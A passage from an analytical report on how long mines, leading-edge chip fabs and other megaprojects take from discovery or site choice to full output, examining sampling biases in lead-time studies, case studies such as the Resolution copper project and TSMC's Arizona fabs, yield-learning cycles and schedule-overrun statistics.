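| Ramp-up | Output climbs to the design rate | Faults in the plant, the ore itself, operators' experience |

The stages overlap, and drilling often continues throughout the studies. For copper, S&P Global's *Copper Discoveries Lag as Industry Focuses on Expansion Over Addition* (2026) dates a discovery from the first drilling programme that found potentially profitable metal and eventually led to a measured deposit. Lead times measured from that date exclude earlier prospecting and failed searches. According to the World Gold Council's *How Gold is Mined*, less than 0.1 percent of prospected sites become productive mines.

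Suppose a copper deposit needs 200 holes, each 600 metres deep, the recent average according to S&P Global. If a rig drills 30 metres a day and the weather allows 200 days of drilling a year, five rigs take four years. In 2010, when the average hole was about 400 metres deep, the same number of holes would have taken two years and eight months. Ten rigs would halve the time, but geologists use the results of one round of holes to place the next, so they cannot drill all the holes at once.

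Some of the tests are slow too. Geochemists wet samples of crushed waste rock every week for at least 20 weeks, and often for more than a year, to find out whether the rock will release acid. Copper ore that the owner plans to dissolve with acid may need months in a test column. If later drilling reaches a different type of ore, the laboratory may have to repeat the tests.

On US federal land, the agencies have to accept the mine plan as complete before the environmental review can start. Bonakdarpour and colleagues say this acceptance often takes years. Construction can also be slow, because only a small crew fits at the bottom of a shaft. At two metres a day, sinking one kilometre takes 500 days. Manalo found that open pits take slightly less time to build than underground mines, but almost five months longer overall, because their studies and permits take longer.

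### Whether lead times have tripled since the 1990s

*From 6 years to 18 years* (Manalo, 2025) reports an average lead time of 17.8 years for mines that opened between 2020 and 2024, nearly three times the average for mines that opened in the 1990s. *From Discovery to Delay* (Manalo, 2026) reports an average of 16 years for 232 mines, with 14 years for the 203 operating mines and nearly 30 for the 29 that have not opened. It puts the last figure at five times the 1990s average, so both papers imply a 1990s average of about six years.

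The studies differ in which mines they admit.

| Study | Mines | Which mines qualify | Average, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manalo (2023) | 127 | Discovered since 1980 and opened 2002–2023 | 15.7 |
| Manalo (2024) | – | Opened since 2000 | About 16 |
| Bonakdarpour and colleagues | 268 | The 127 above and 141 not yet operating | 20.8 for gold, 24.1 for copper |
| Manalo (2025) | – | Operating mines and 20 not yet operating | 15.5 |
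| Manalo (2026) | 232 | Discovered and opened 1990–2025, and 29 not yet operating | 16 |

Under the 2026 rule, the study excludes any mine discovered before 1990. A mine that opened in 1999 can therefore have a lead time of at most about ten years, while one that opened in 2022 can have a lead time of up to 32 years. This would make the average for the 1990s low even if mines had always taken equally long to develop.

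Suppose that lead times have never changed and are spread evenly between 2 and 30 years, with an average of 16. If explorers find the same number of deposits every year and the study drops those found before 1990, the remaining mines that opened in the 1990s have an average lead time of only 4.3 years. Those that opened between 2020 and 2024 average 16 years, so the sampling rule alone produces a nearly fourfold apparent increase.

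Manalo gives no cut-off for the 2025 study. The study includes Russian deposits from the late 1980s, so its cut-off may have been looser, but a six-year baseline is hard to trust without knowing how many slower mines the study left out.

The figure of nearly 30 years also draws on projects that have not yet opened, and slow projects are overrepresented among these because they stay in development longer. If explorers find two deposits a year, one that takes ten years to develop and one that takes 30, the mines that open each year will have an average lead time of 20 years. But the projects in development at any moment will include ten quick ones and 30 slow ones, with an average lead time of 25 years. S&P also had to estimate opening dates for projects whose owners had given none.

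Leaving out unopened projects, by contrast, biases the average downward. A deposit discovered in 2015 can count as an operating mine in the 2026 study only if it opened within about ten years, so the 14-year average for operating mines is probably too low.

Later openings give a fairer comparison. Manalo (2024) found an average lead time of 12.7 years for mines that opened between 2005 and 2009 and 17.9 years for those that opened between 2020 and 2023. If this study used the same 1980 cut-off as the previous year's study, and we assume the same invented spread of lead times, the sampling rule would explain about 1.5 of the 5.2 extra years. Crux Investor reports that the average had already reached 16.4 years for mines that opened between 2010 and 2014, so most of the increase came early.

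A better method is to record what share of all the deposits discovered in a given decade has become mines after five years, ten years and so on. MinEx Consulting's *Time delay between discovery and development* (2017) did this with 4,676 discoveries made since 1950, of which companies had developed 45 percent. It found that a smaller share of recent discoveries was becoming mines and that the delay had grown to about 20 years, compared with a simple average of 12.4 years for all the developed deposits. Lead times have probably lengthened by several years, but most of the apparent tripling could come from the choice of sample.

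### The American average of 29 years

Bonakdarpour and colleagues calculated that a mine in the United States takes almost 29 years from discovery to production, longer than in any other country except Zambia. The National Mining Association, which represents American mining companies and campaigns for faster permits, supported the study and agreed on its scope. S&P says the association provided no data and that it alone is responsible for the conclusions.

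The average covers 13 mines, only three of which were operating. Those three had averaged 13 years in Manalo's 2023 study, so the other ten must average about 34 years. The analysts assumed that projects without an opening date would open in 2030. They call this optimistic, and some may never open.

The sample includes a Nevada lithium deposit discovered in 1978, decades before electric cars created much demand for lithium. None of the three operating mines is on federal land, and the ten unopened projects contain, on average, almost nine times as much metal by value. The sample is too small and too mixed to give a typical American lead time, though large deposits on federal land may well take decades to develop. Only a year later, Manalo (2025) put the American average at 19.1 years.

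### Waiting for a price or a lender

The averages include years when nobody worked on the deposit. If an owner abandons a copper deposit for ten years because the price is too low, and a new owner then resumes drilling, those ten years count as exploration and studies. The 11.9 years are therefore an upper limit on the average time spent exploring and studying a deposit.

S&P's studies do not separate active years from idle ones, but the fastest mines give some idea of the minimum. The fastest of the 127 mines took six years. If its construction took the average 2.3 years, the other stages took less than four. Deeper or more complex deposits need more drilling and tests, so only part of the gap between four years and the average for those stages is idle time.

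The Celestial nickel mine in the Philippines opened in 2022, 29 years after its discovery. According to Manalo, 12 of those years fell between the end of the feasibility studies and the start of production, while the project changed hands and its owners struggled to raise money. Nickel mines take 3.9 years to build on average, so construction probably began about eight years after the studies ended. The owners of Russia's Bystrinskoye copper mine finished their feasibility study in 2011, 25 years after the discovery, and then had trouble raising money. The mine opened in 2018.

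Metal prices matter because a mine has to repay its capital over many years. MinEx Consulting's *Key issues affecting the time delay between discovery and development* (2014) concludes that a project may wait decades, through several business cycles, before it is built. Of recent delays to copper projects, it attributes 23 percent to cost overruns, 21 percent to poor economics, and 15 percent each to social issues and missing infrastructure.

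Manalo (2026) blames permitting for most of the delay at mines that have not opened. By contrast, MinEx Consulting's *The fingerprint of a successful discovery* (2025) reports that 52 percent of 250 copper and gold projects at the prefeasibility or feasibility stage had stalled, half of them because of poor economics and the other half over environmental, social or governance issues. S&P Global also counts 165 major copper discoveries that have yet to produce. Of these, 135 lack a finished feasibility study, so permits cannot be the only thing delaying them.

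A mine that gets its permit quickly may still take years to open. Michigan approved the Eagle nickel and copper mine in 2007, just over a year after its feasibility studies ended, but the mine did not open until 2014.

### Resolution, a copper mine in Arizona

Rio Tinto and BHP, two of the world's largest mining companies, own the Resolution project. The deposit lies more than a kilometre underground, partly beneath Oak Flat, an area of federal land that Native American tribes consider sacred. The owners plan to acquire about 2,400 acres there in exchange for about 5,000 acres elsewhere in Arizona.

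| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1995 | Geologists discover the deposit |
| November 2013 | The owners submit a mine plan to the US Forest Service |
| December 2014 | Congress authorises the land exchange |
| March 2016 | The Forest Service announces an environmental impact statement |
| January 2021 | The Forest Service publishes the final statement |
| March 2021 | The government withdraws the statement |
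| June 2025 | The Forest Service publishes a new version |
| August 2025 | A federal appeals court blocks the exchange |
| March 2026 | The court lets the exchange proceed, and the statement receives approval |
| Mid-2030s | Production could begin, according to Rio Tinto's head of copper |

The owners took 18 years to submit a mine plan, and spent part of that time drilling the deposit and sinking a shaft about two kilometres deep. The government and the courts then took more than 12 years to reach the approvals of March 2026. The first environmental review took less than five of those years, and more than five passed between its final statement and the approvals.

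The project still needs state permits for water, air and tailings (the waste left after processing), as well as approval of its detailed mine plan. Manalo warns that further lawsuits may delay it and that the depth will make construction slower than at a typical mine. If production starts in 2035, it will be 40 years after discovery and about nine years after the approvals of 2026.

### The climb to design output

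S&P stops counting when production starts. Ausenco, an engineering firm that designs mines, cites research by the bank RBC in *getting to nameplate faster managing the known unknowns* (2026). In that research, the average new mine took ten quarters to process ore steadily at its design rate. Adding these 2.5 years to S&P's 15.7 gives about 18 years from discovery to full output. This may be slightly too long, because some companies declare commercial production only after ramp-up is well under way.

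In 1998, the metallurgist Terry McNulty plotted output as a percentage of design capacity against time since commissioning for 41 metallurgical and chemical plants. He grouped the plants into four curves, from Series 1, the fastest, to Series 4. Hatch's *The Ramp up Series Beyond the Curves* (2025) lists what the plants in each group had in common.

| Curve | Typical features |
|---|---|
| Series 1 | Mature technology, detailed pilot tests, trained staff |
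| Series 2 | Prototype equipment, incomplete pilot tests or unrepresentative ore samples, or severe heat, pressure or corrosion |
| Series 3 | Problems from Series 2, plus very limited pilot tests, poorly understood ore, serious design flaws or fast-tracked engineering and construction |
| Series 4 | Problems from Series 2 and 3, plus poorly understood chemistry, undersized equipment or prototypes in at least two critical steps |

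McNulty and others have since extended the collection to more than 150 projects. Hatch's *Part 5 The ramp up series Beyond the curves* (2026) says a quarter of ramp-ups still fail. Hatch sells commissioning services and works with McNulty. McNulty took the original cases from his own files and looked for their common features after he knew how each plant had performed, so the groups may look more distinct than they would in a random sample.

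McNulty told CIM Magazine's *equal parts innovation and risk management* that he had expected innovation itself to be the danger, but changed his mind because several plants with proven technology had also started badly. He thinks a well-prepared plant can reach full design capacity within its first year. An older statistical study, *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981), gives new technology a larger role. It used data on 44 plants built by 34 companies, more than half of which missed their production goals in the second six months after start-up. New technology and whether the plant processed solids, as nearly all mines do, explained most of the variation in performance.

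Both findings can be true if new processes have more unknowns and owners do not always test for them. The plant at the Goro nickel mine in New Caledonia treats ore with hot sulphuric acid under pressure, one of the severe conditions on McNulty's list. It began production in 2010 and had not reached its design output a decade later.

The time saved by skipping tests can therefore be lost to a slower rise in output. Suppose an owner drops a 12-month pilot programme and the plant opens a year earlier, but output then takes 36 months to climb steadily to the design rate instead of 12. Three years after opening, the plant has produced the equivalent of 18 months at full output. If the owner had run the tests and opened a year later, the plant would have produced the same amount by that date, without the cost of fixing the faults.

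## The schedule of a leading-edge chip fab from site selection to volume output

A fab's lead time usually starts with the search for a site and ends, like a mine's, with a slow climb to design output. On TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up.

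### One fab, month by month

The table gives a schedule for an invented fab in the United States. Two of its figures come from Exyte, a company that designs and builds fabs: 14 months of permits and design before construction, then 24 months until the fab can start making wafers, the silicon discs that carry the chips. The ramp-up starts with the first wafers in month 38 and lasts two years, the upper end of Wei's range. The rest of the split is invented.

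| Months | Stage | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Before 0 | Site choice | The owner compares land, power, water and vibration |
| 0–14 | Permits and design | Engineers list the machines and draw the foundations; authorities review emissions |
| 14–24 | Shell | Crews pour foundations, erect the frame and close the roof |
| 20–30 | Cleanroom and utilities | Crews install air filters, pipes, pumps and power supplies |
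| 28–36 | First tools | Crews move in and connect the first complete set of machines |
| 32–38 | Qualification | Engineers run test wafers through each machine |
| 38–41 | First wafers | The first wafers pass through every step |
| 41–62 | Ramp-up | Engineers raise the yield (the share of chips that work) while crews add machines |

Few sites suit a fab. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites estimates that a fab uses about five million gallons of water a day and as much electricity as 50,000 homes. The electricity supply also has to be steady. When the Texas grid failed in February 2021, chip factories there closed for several weeks, costing Samsung more than $270 million. Vibration from passing trains and lorries can disturb machines that print patterns a few nanometres wide, so owners look for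 sites away from railways, airports and main roads. Software could shortlist sites quickly, but someone still has to measure the vibration, and the utility has to agree to supply the power. Singapore shortens this stage by preparing plots with roads and power in advance.

Fabs release solvents, acids and greenhouse gases, so a fab in the United States may need an air permit before construction. Permitting under the Clean Air Act took 12 to 18 months for some large projects, according to a 2017 White House report cited by VerWey. The Environmental Protection Agency later set a goal of six months. Equipment changes can require further permits, but a flexible permit in Oregon let Intel make 150 to 200 changes as long as total emissions stayed under a limit. VerWey also feared that federal subsidies would trigger a full environmental review, but Congress has since exempted some fabs.

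In *Closing The Loop* (Wachsnicht, 2022), the chief operating officer of the contractor JE Dunn describes three overlapping parts of construction. Crews first put up the building and its main utilities. They then run smaller pipes from the mains to each bay of the cleanroom, often on racks assembled in an off-site workshop. Finally they install the machines, which the industry calls tools. Cleaning rules become stricter at each stage, because dust left in a duct during construction could later land on a wafer. Before the tools arrive, fans keep the air pressure slightly higher inside than outside so that dust can't drift in.

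Each tool needs power, water, gases, chemicals and exhaust. Crews connect these utilities in stages, with three safety inspections. After the first inspection, the tool has power and some gases, so the vendor's engineers can begin setting it up. The second inspection covers chemicals, and the third covers the most flammable and toxic gases.

A large fab can hold 2,000 tools with about 50 connections each, according to a Semiconductor Digest report on a talk by Exyte executive Herbert Blaschitz. To install all 2,000 tools and their roughly 100,000 connections in a year of 250 working days, crews would have to finish eight tools and about 400 connections a day. But the fab can process its first wafers with one complete set of tools, so production can begin long before the last tool arrives.

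Qualification starts with individual tools. Engineers check, for example, whether a machine deposits a film of the right thickness without adding particles, and whether two machines of the same type give the same result. Customers then want proof that finished chips last. A common life test runs chips at high temperature for 1,000 hours, or almost six weeks.

### Planning back from the first tool

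Fab planners usually start from the date when the first tool must be ready to connect and work backwards. Suppose that date is month 28 and the owner wants a month of slack. Crews must then finish and test the pipes there by month 27, so if the work takes three months, they must start by month 24. If drawing the pipes and assembling the racks takes another six months, the chip maker must settle the layout of its tools by month 18, when the building is still a shell.

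Wachsnicht recommends this approach because the choice of tools determines the size and route of almost every pipe. In his experience, owners often bring in the installation team too late, and the builders then learn of requirements that their building cannot meet. His company sells the planning service he recommends, but the pipes do depend on the tools, and a chip maker that swaps one tool for another in month 22 may have to scrap racks that the workshop has already welded. *Four Lessons from Four Decades of Building Fabs*, a presentation by another contractor, Austin Commercial, also advises ordering cleanroom systems, gas equipment and tools early.

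Money is another reason to plan around the tools. Semiconductor Digest puts the cost of a large fab at more than $20 billion, including only $4 billion to $6 billion for the building. If $15 billion of tools sat idle and capital cost 10 percent a year, each month would cost the owner $125 million. The owner therefore has good reason to finish the building a little early, even at extra cost, so that it doesn't hold up the tools.

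The tools can also delay the fab, since some, such as EUV lithography machines, take a long time to deliver. If they arrive late, designing the fab's pipes faster won't start production any sooner.

### Why fabs take longer in the United States

*Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*, from Tom's Hardware, gives Exyte's figures by region. The last column shows VerWey's average time from the start of construction to the start of production for 635 fabs built on new sites from 1990 to 2020. His regions are the Americas, Europe with the Middle East, all of Southeast Asia, and Taiwan.

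| Region | Months before construction (Exyte) | Months of construction (Exyte) | Total (Exyte) | Construction to production (VerWey) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 | 24 | 38 | 24 |
| Europe | 10 | 24 | 34 | 23 |
| Singapore and Malaysia | 7 | 16 | 23 | 26 |
| Taiwan | 6 | 13 | 19 | 21 |

According to Exyte's figures, a fab takes 19 months longer in the United States than in Taiwan. Eight of those months come before construction and 11 during it, so faster permits and design could close less than half of the gap.

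Exyte gives a range of 14 to 20 months for permits and design in the United States, but its total assumes that construction starts in month 14. Either design continues for six months after construction starts, or some projects take 20 months to start construction and 44 in all. Exyte combines permits with design, so its figures don't show how long either takes alone. In Taiwan the two together take as little as six months before construction starts, so a builder needs at most about six months of design before breaking ground on a familiar type of fab.

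In VerWey's data, the gap between the Americas and Taiwan is much smaller, at three months, and Southeast Asia is the slowest region instead of the second fastest. Part of the difference comes from the age of the fabs, since the gap was nine months in the 2010s, when American fabs averaged 918 days from construction to production and Taiwanese fabs averaged 642. The American average covers only 22 fabs. VerWey's figures also mix small fabs with large ones and leave out extensions to existing fabs.

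Even in the 2010s, the average Taiwanese fab took 21 months to build, not 13. Blaschitz's example from Taiwan was a single very large fab, finished in about 20 months including permits and design. Exyte's figure for Taiwan may therefore be closer to the best case than the average. Exyte sells fab construction, and Blaschitz used the comparison to recommend testing fabs on digital models before building them, so he had a reason to stress how slow Western projects are.

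His explanations are still plausible. Taiwanese crews work around the clock, while American and European crews generally do not. The Taiwanese crews also have so much practice that their drawings can leave out half of what a Western contractor needs. An inexperienced crew therefore needs more design work as well as more time on site.

Semiconductor Digest puts the construction labour at 30 to 40 million hours. If each person works 2,000 hours a year, completing 35 million hours in Exyte's 24 months would take 8,750 people. SEMI, the chip equipment industry's association, gives a similar figure of about 10,000 workers a day for a large project. Finishing the work in 13 months would take about 16,000 people. Spread evenly over three shifts, about 5,400 of them would be on site at once, so round-the-clock work could shorten construction without more crowding. But it would require almost twice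 as many skilled workers, who are already scarce in the United States.

### TSMC's first fab in Arizona

TSMC had built nearly all its advanced fabs in Taiwan before it chose Phoenix. It was the only bidder when the state auctioned the 1,129-acre site, according to the Arizona Technology Council's *TSMC announced its Arizona microchip factory 3 years ago*. Construction began in April 2021, according to a TSMC fact sheet reposted on SemiWiki.

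| Date | Event | Months from start of construction |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | TSMC announces the fab | −11 |
| December 2020 | It buys the site | −4 |
| April 2021 | Construction begins | 0 |
| December 2022 | It holds a ceremony for the first tools | 20 |
| July 2023 | It postpones production from 2024 to 2025 | 27 |
| Late 2024 | Test production begins | About 43 |
| Early 2025 | Volume production begins | About 46 |

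TSMC blamed the delay on a shortage of workers experienced in installing fab tools, and said it would bring technicians from Taiwan. Arizona's construction unions rejected this and accused the company of poor management and of looking for an excuse to import cheaper labour. The two sides reached an agreement in December 2023, which TSMC says focuses on building up a construction workforce.

Most of the lost time probably came during fitting out, hook-up and qualification. Construction began 11 months after the announcement, so neither permits nor early design held the project up for long. The federal government did not announce its subsidy until April 2024, so a review tied to that money could not have delayed the start. The first tools came 20 months into construction, but test production took about two more years. At Exyte's American pace, all of construction takes 24 months.

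A shortage of experienced installers, bad management or both could have produced this pattern. If TSMC brought drawings that left out what Taiwanese crews already knew, American electricians and pipefitters would have had to stop and ask, however skilled they were. More complete drawings could have saved some of that time, and better software could have helped produce them. *Epilogue* (2026), a case study of the project, reports that early yields were comparable to those at similar fabs in Taiwan, which suggests that the manufacturing process transferred well.

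### Later fabs in Arizona, Japan and Taiwan

TSMC's second fab in Arizona looks faster or slower depending on where the clock starts.

| Fab | Construction began | First tools | Volume production | Months from construction to volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona 1 | April 2021 | December 2022 | Early 2025 | About 46 |
| Arizona 2 | By December 2022 | Late 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 (planned) | At least 55 |
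| Arizona 3 | April 2025 | September 2027 (planned) | – | – |
| Kumamoto 1, Japan | April 2022 | – | Late 2024 | About 32 |

TSMC (2022) first planned to open the second fab in 2026 and later moved the date to 2028. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026) reports that the company then brought it forward to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner. Even with the earlier date, the second fab will have taken longer than the first, counting from the start of construction.

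The last phase, from the arrival of tools to volume production, should be much shorter, however. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) has the tools arriving in the fourth quarter of 2026. If volume production starts on time, this phase will take about nine months, compared with about 26 at the first fab. Wei said in April 2026 that construction was complete. The crews may have spent the following months fitting out the cleanroom, or the building may have waited for tools, but in either case faster design would not have opened the fab sooner.

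According to Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026), a German report based on a Taiwanese newspaper, TSMC has cut the time it needs to build a fab abroad from about six quarters to four or five. Those figures can't cover the whole of construction, because the third Arizona fab is due to receive its first tools 29 months, almost ten quarters, after ground-breaking.

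Kumamoto's first fab went from construction to volume production in about 32 months, 14 fewer than Arizona's. Japan has many experienced fab builders, and in VerWey's data it builds faster than any other region, averaging 584 days. But the Kumamoto fab makes older types of chip that need fewer and simpler steps, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of the location.

In Taiwan, the time from announcement to production can understate how long a fab takes to build. In April 2026, Wei said that TSMC was adding a 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, with volume production in the first half of 2027. That is at most 14 months later, so work must have been well under way. Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) reports plans for one more fab, announced in October 2026, with production due to start in the first half of 2028. That interval of 15 to 20 months is close to Exyte's 19 months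 for Taiwan, but TSMC may again have started before the announcement. It is also building within an existing cluster of fabs, where it already has staff, suppliers and a working process.

Elon Musk's planned Terafab has none of these advantages. Its targets are a test chip in May or June 2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC's A.I. Demand Surges* (2026), though Musk admits that the schedule is very uncertain. When asked about the project in April 2026, Wei said there were "no shortcuts". He was talking about a possible competitor, but TSMC's own record in Arizona supports his claim.

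### Why the yield takes months to improve

Volume production usually begins well below full output. TSMC's 2-nanometre process entered volume production at the end of 2025 and accounted for 3 percent of the company's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8 percent in the third. Part of the delay in reaching full output comes from adding tools, and part from the time each wafer spends in the fab.

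A leading-edge wafer goes through more than a thousand steps, such as depositing a film, printing a pattern and etching it. It visits many of the same tools again and again, often queueing before each visit, and typically takes about three months to finish. Only then can engineers test complete chips. If too many fail, they look for the cause, change a step and send more wafers through. The number of such learning cycles in a year is:

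cycles per year = 365 ÷ (days in process + days of analysis and decisions)

Suppose a wafer spends 90 days in process, engineers need 20 days to test it and find the fault, and they take another 10 to agree on a change. Each cycle lasts 120 days, so they complete about three a year. If software did the analysis and made the decision instantly, they would still complete only about four, because each wafer would take 90 days to process.

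The limit applies only to changes that build on one another. A fab starts new wafers every day, and engineers can test several settings at once by splitting a batch. They also inspect wafers between steps, which reveals some faults within days. But if a second change depends on how the first one worked in a finished chip, they have to wait for that chip to be finished.

A simple model shows how the cycles add up. If defects land at random and any one of them ruins a chip, then:

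yield = e^(−chip area × defects per unit of area)

For a chip of one square centimetre, one defect per square centimetre gives a yield of 37 percent, and 0.1 gives 90 percent. If a new process starts at one defect per square centimetre and each cycle removes 30 percent of the remaining defects, engineers need seven cycles to get below 0.1. The table compares this with two other cases.

| Starting point | Defects removed per cycle | Cycles | Months at 120 days a cycle | Months at 90 days a cycle |
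|---|---|---|---|---|
| New process, 1 defect per cm² | 30% | 7 | 28 | 21 |
| New process, 1 defect per cm² | 50% | 4 | 16 | 12 |
| Copied process, 0.2 defects per cm² | 30% | 2 | 8 | 6 |

Instant analysis saves seven months on the new process. Better analysis, which finds more of the causes in each cycle, saves 12 months even if it is no faster. Advanced AI might help most by choosing better experiments, because each experiment avoided saves the 90 days in process as well as the analysis time. It is unknown how much better AI could do this than today's engineers, and some faults may show up only after others are fixed.

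### Short loops and copied processes

Engineers can avoid some of the wait by running short loops, which send test wafers through only part of the process. To study a fault in the wiring, for example, they can build a few wiring layers on a blank wafer and measure whether current flows. If a short loop takes 15 days and the analysis takes five, they can complete 18 cycles a year, compared with 24 if the analysis were instant.

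Suppose a fault takes four attempts to fix. Four full cycles would take 480 days, while three short loops and a final full cycle to confirm the result on working chips would take 180. Instant analysis would cut these times to 360 and 135 days. The short loops save far more time than faster analysis, but they cannot reveal a fault that arises only when early and late steps interact.

A fab can also let urgent wafers skip the queues. If 40 of the 90 days were spent queueing, a priority batch could finish in 50. Other wafers would then wait longer, so engineers can prioritize only a small share of wafers.

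Of the options in the table, copying a proven process saves the most time, because a fab that starts with fewer defects needs fewer cycles. Under a rule it called Copy Exactly, Intel had new fabs reproduce the equipment and settings of the fab that developed the process. Engineers still have to check that the new tools, water and air give the same results.

A fab that copies an existing process also gets an older one. TSMC starts its newest processes in Taiwan because, according to Wei, they need close contact with its research staff. The 3-nanometre process entered volume production there in late 2022 and is due to reach Arizona almost five years later. The lead time for a new process starts earlier because it includes development. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that developing a new technology, building the capacity and ramping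 it up now takes five to seven years.

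## How often megaprojects run late, and in which phases

TSMC's first fab in Arizona and the EPRs in Europe opened later than planned. To find out how common such delays are, researchers have compared planned and actual results for thousands of projects. Many are megaprojects, which usually means they cost at least $1 billion, but the datasets also include smaller projects.

Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford academic, compiled one of the largest databases of projects. It held over 16,000 when he and the journalist Dan Gardner published *How Big Things Get Done*. The Economist's *Why do big projects go wrong* (2023) reports that, by his count, 8.5 percent met their cost and time estimates, and 0.5 percent also delivered the promised benefits. Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026) gives newer figures from Flyvbjerg's Oxford colleague Alexander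 Budzier. Half of the projects kept to budget, 8 percent were also on time, and 0.5 percent met their targets for cost, time and benefits.

These shares imply that only about one in six of the projects that kept to budget also finished on time. They don't show how often projects run late overall, because the 8 percent excludes projects that finished on time but over budget. They also don't show whether a late project was delayed by one month or ten years.

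### Delays by type of project

Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2014), in *Should we build more large dams?*, studied 245 dams built between 1934 and 2007. They measured the time from approval by the main lenders and decision makers to full commercial operation. The average dam was planned to take 73 months and took 103. Eight out of ten were late, and the mean overrun was 44 percent and the median 27 percent. Planners had not become more accurate over time.

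Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2019), in *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project*, enlarged the sample for a Canadian inquiry and compared dams with other projects. They measured time from the decision to build to the start of commercial operation.

| Type | Projects | Mean schedule overrun | Share that ran late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 191 | 65% | 93% |
| Rail | 308 | 48% | 80% |
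| Hydroelectric dams | 274 | 42% | 80% |
| Coal, gas, oil and diesel power | 124 | 36% | 76% |
| Bridges | 51 | 23% | 74% |
| Wind power | 53 | 22% | 64% |
| Tunnels | 56 | 22% | 50% |
| Roads | 963 | 20% | 71% |
| Transmission lines | 50 | 8% | 12% |
| Solar power | 39 | 0% | 22% |

Flyvbjerg and Budzier had too few schedules to compare mining, oil and gas projects between countries, but the Canadian ones ran late by 16 percent on average. They give a median overrun only for dams, again 27 percent.

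Sovacool, Gilbert and Nugent (2014), in *An international comparative assessment of construction cost overruns for electricity infrastructure*, reported an average cost overrun of 66.3 percent on 401 projects. A 2025 study by Benjamin Sovacool and Hanee Ryu covers 662 energy projects built since 1936, which finished almost two years late on average, according to Hurley's summary for Boston University. Power Magazine's *Beyond Traditional Controls* reports schedule overruns of 64 percent for nuclear plants and 58.8 percent for geothermal plants, while solar plants finished close to plan. The nuclear figure almost matches Flyvbjerg and Budzier's, though the two datasets probably share many reactors.

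Merrow's book *Industrial Megaprojects* (2011) deals more directly with mines and process plants. It classes about 65 percent of more than 300 industrial megaprojects as failures. A project counted as a failure if it exceeded its budget or execution schedule by more than 25 percent, or if it still had serious production problems in its second year, so the 65 percent is not the share that ran late.

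### Why the average misleads

Suppose nine plants each overrun their schedules by 10 percent and a tenth overruns by 300 percent. The mean overrun is 39 percent, but an owner who added that much to every schedule would allow far too much time for nine plants and far too little for the tenth. The median, 10 percent, describes the typical plant but does not reflect the risk of an extreme overrun.

Dam cost overruns have a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. The worst of the 269 dams with cost data, Višegrad, overran its budget by 5,142 percent. Without it, the mean overrun would fall from 96 percent to about 77 percent.

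Schedule overruns have a lighter tail. The most delayed dam overran its schedule by 402 percent, but leaving it out would lower the mean overrun only from 42 percent to about 40.5 percent. Still, 6 percent of the dams took at least 127 percent longer than planned. Some transmission lines also ran far behind schedule, although their average overrun was low. If the 88 percent that weren't late finished exactly on time, the late ones must have overrun by about two thirds on average. The sample has only 50 lines, so that estimate is based on about six late ones.

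Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) found in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* that the cost overruns of computing projects follow a power law. If the tail of such a distribution is heavy enough, even a large sample gives an unreliable mean, because one new extreme overrun can shift it.

The mean is still the right figure for some questions, such as the total delay across many projects. A government that plans to build 50 similar dams can estimate that total by multiplying the mean delay by 50, but the owner of one dam needs the whole distribution.

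### Where the delay builds up

The dam and energy studies report one total delay per project, without dividing it among phases. To divide it, a researcher would need planned and actual dates for each milestone:

delay added in a phase = months late at its end − months late at its start

For example, an invented plant might have these dates, counted from the first study.

| Milestone | Planned month | Actual month | Months late | Added since last milestone |
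|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment decision | 24 | 36 | 12 | 12 |
| Main machine delivered | 48 | 66 | 18 | 6 |
| Construction complete | 60 | 90 | 30 | 12 |
| Commercial operation | 66 | 102 | 36 | 6 |

A study that starts at the investment decision would record a planned duration of 42 months and an actual duration of 66, so it would count only 24 of the 36 months of delay.

The schedule overruns in the comparison by project type all leave out the time before approval. Ansar and colleagues warn that their figures exclude the feasibility studies, environmental studies and political negotiations of that period. This is partly why transmission lines look punctual, since a line like SunZia can spend 15 years reaching construction and then be built on time. IPA found that the time from scoping to the investment decision has grown by 15 percent. This is one of the few measurements of the early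 phases, but it doesn't show whether owners missed their planned dates.

Most of the evidence on procurement shows only how often delays occur. In one survey, for example, 29 percent of American contractors reported delays from electrical equipment, but they did not say how many months they lost.

Construction probably accounts for most of the delay in the datasets. At Vogtle 3, the work before hot testing took longer than the whole plan allowed. The Niagara Tunnel in Ontario, which Flyvbjerg and Budzier describe, opened 42 months late. The rock slowed its boring machine to 6.06 metres a day, from a planned 14.55. If those were averages for the full 10.2 kilometres, boring took about 1,680 days instead of 700, which explains 32 of the 42 months. Faster design work would not have sped up the boring, though better knowledge of the ground might have led to a different plan.

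Commissioning can also add more than a year, as at Vogtle 3, but there are no averages for it. Most of the datasets stop at commercial operation, before the ramp-up. Ansar and colleagues cite the World Commission on Dams as finding that hydroelectric dams generate, on average, only 80 percent of their targeted power in the first year.

Even a complete set of milestones would show when a project lost time but not why, so a delay caused by late drawings could still be recorded in the construction phase.

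### Optimism, deception and incomplete plans

Builders usually blame delays on bad ground, weather, late permits or changes of scope. Flyvbjerg and Budzier accept that these things happen but say plans should have allowed for them, since they have delayed similar projects for decades. They blame two kinds of bias. Optimism bias leads planners to think through the steps of their own project and pay too little attention to how long similar ones took. In political bias, a promoter deliberately promises an early date to win approval, and the politicians who accept it have often left office by the time the plant should open.

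They reject honest error as the main explanation. If it were, about as many projects should finish early as late, and forecasts should improve as planners learn. But 80 percent of the dams were late, and overruns have stayed about the same for 60 years.

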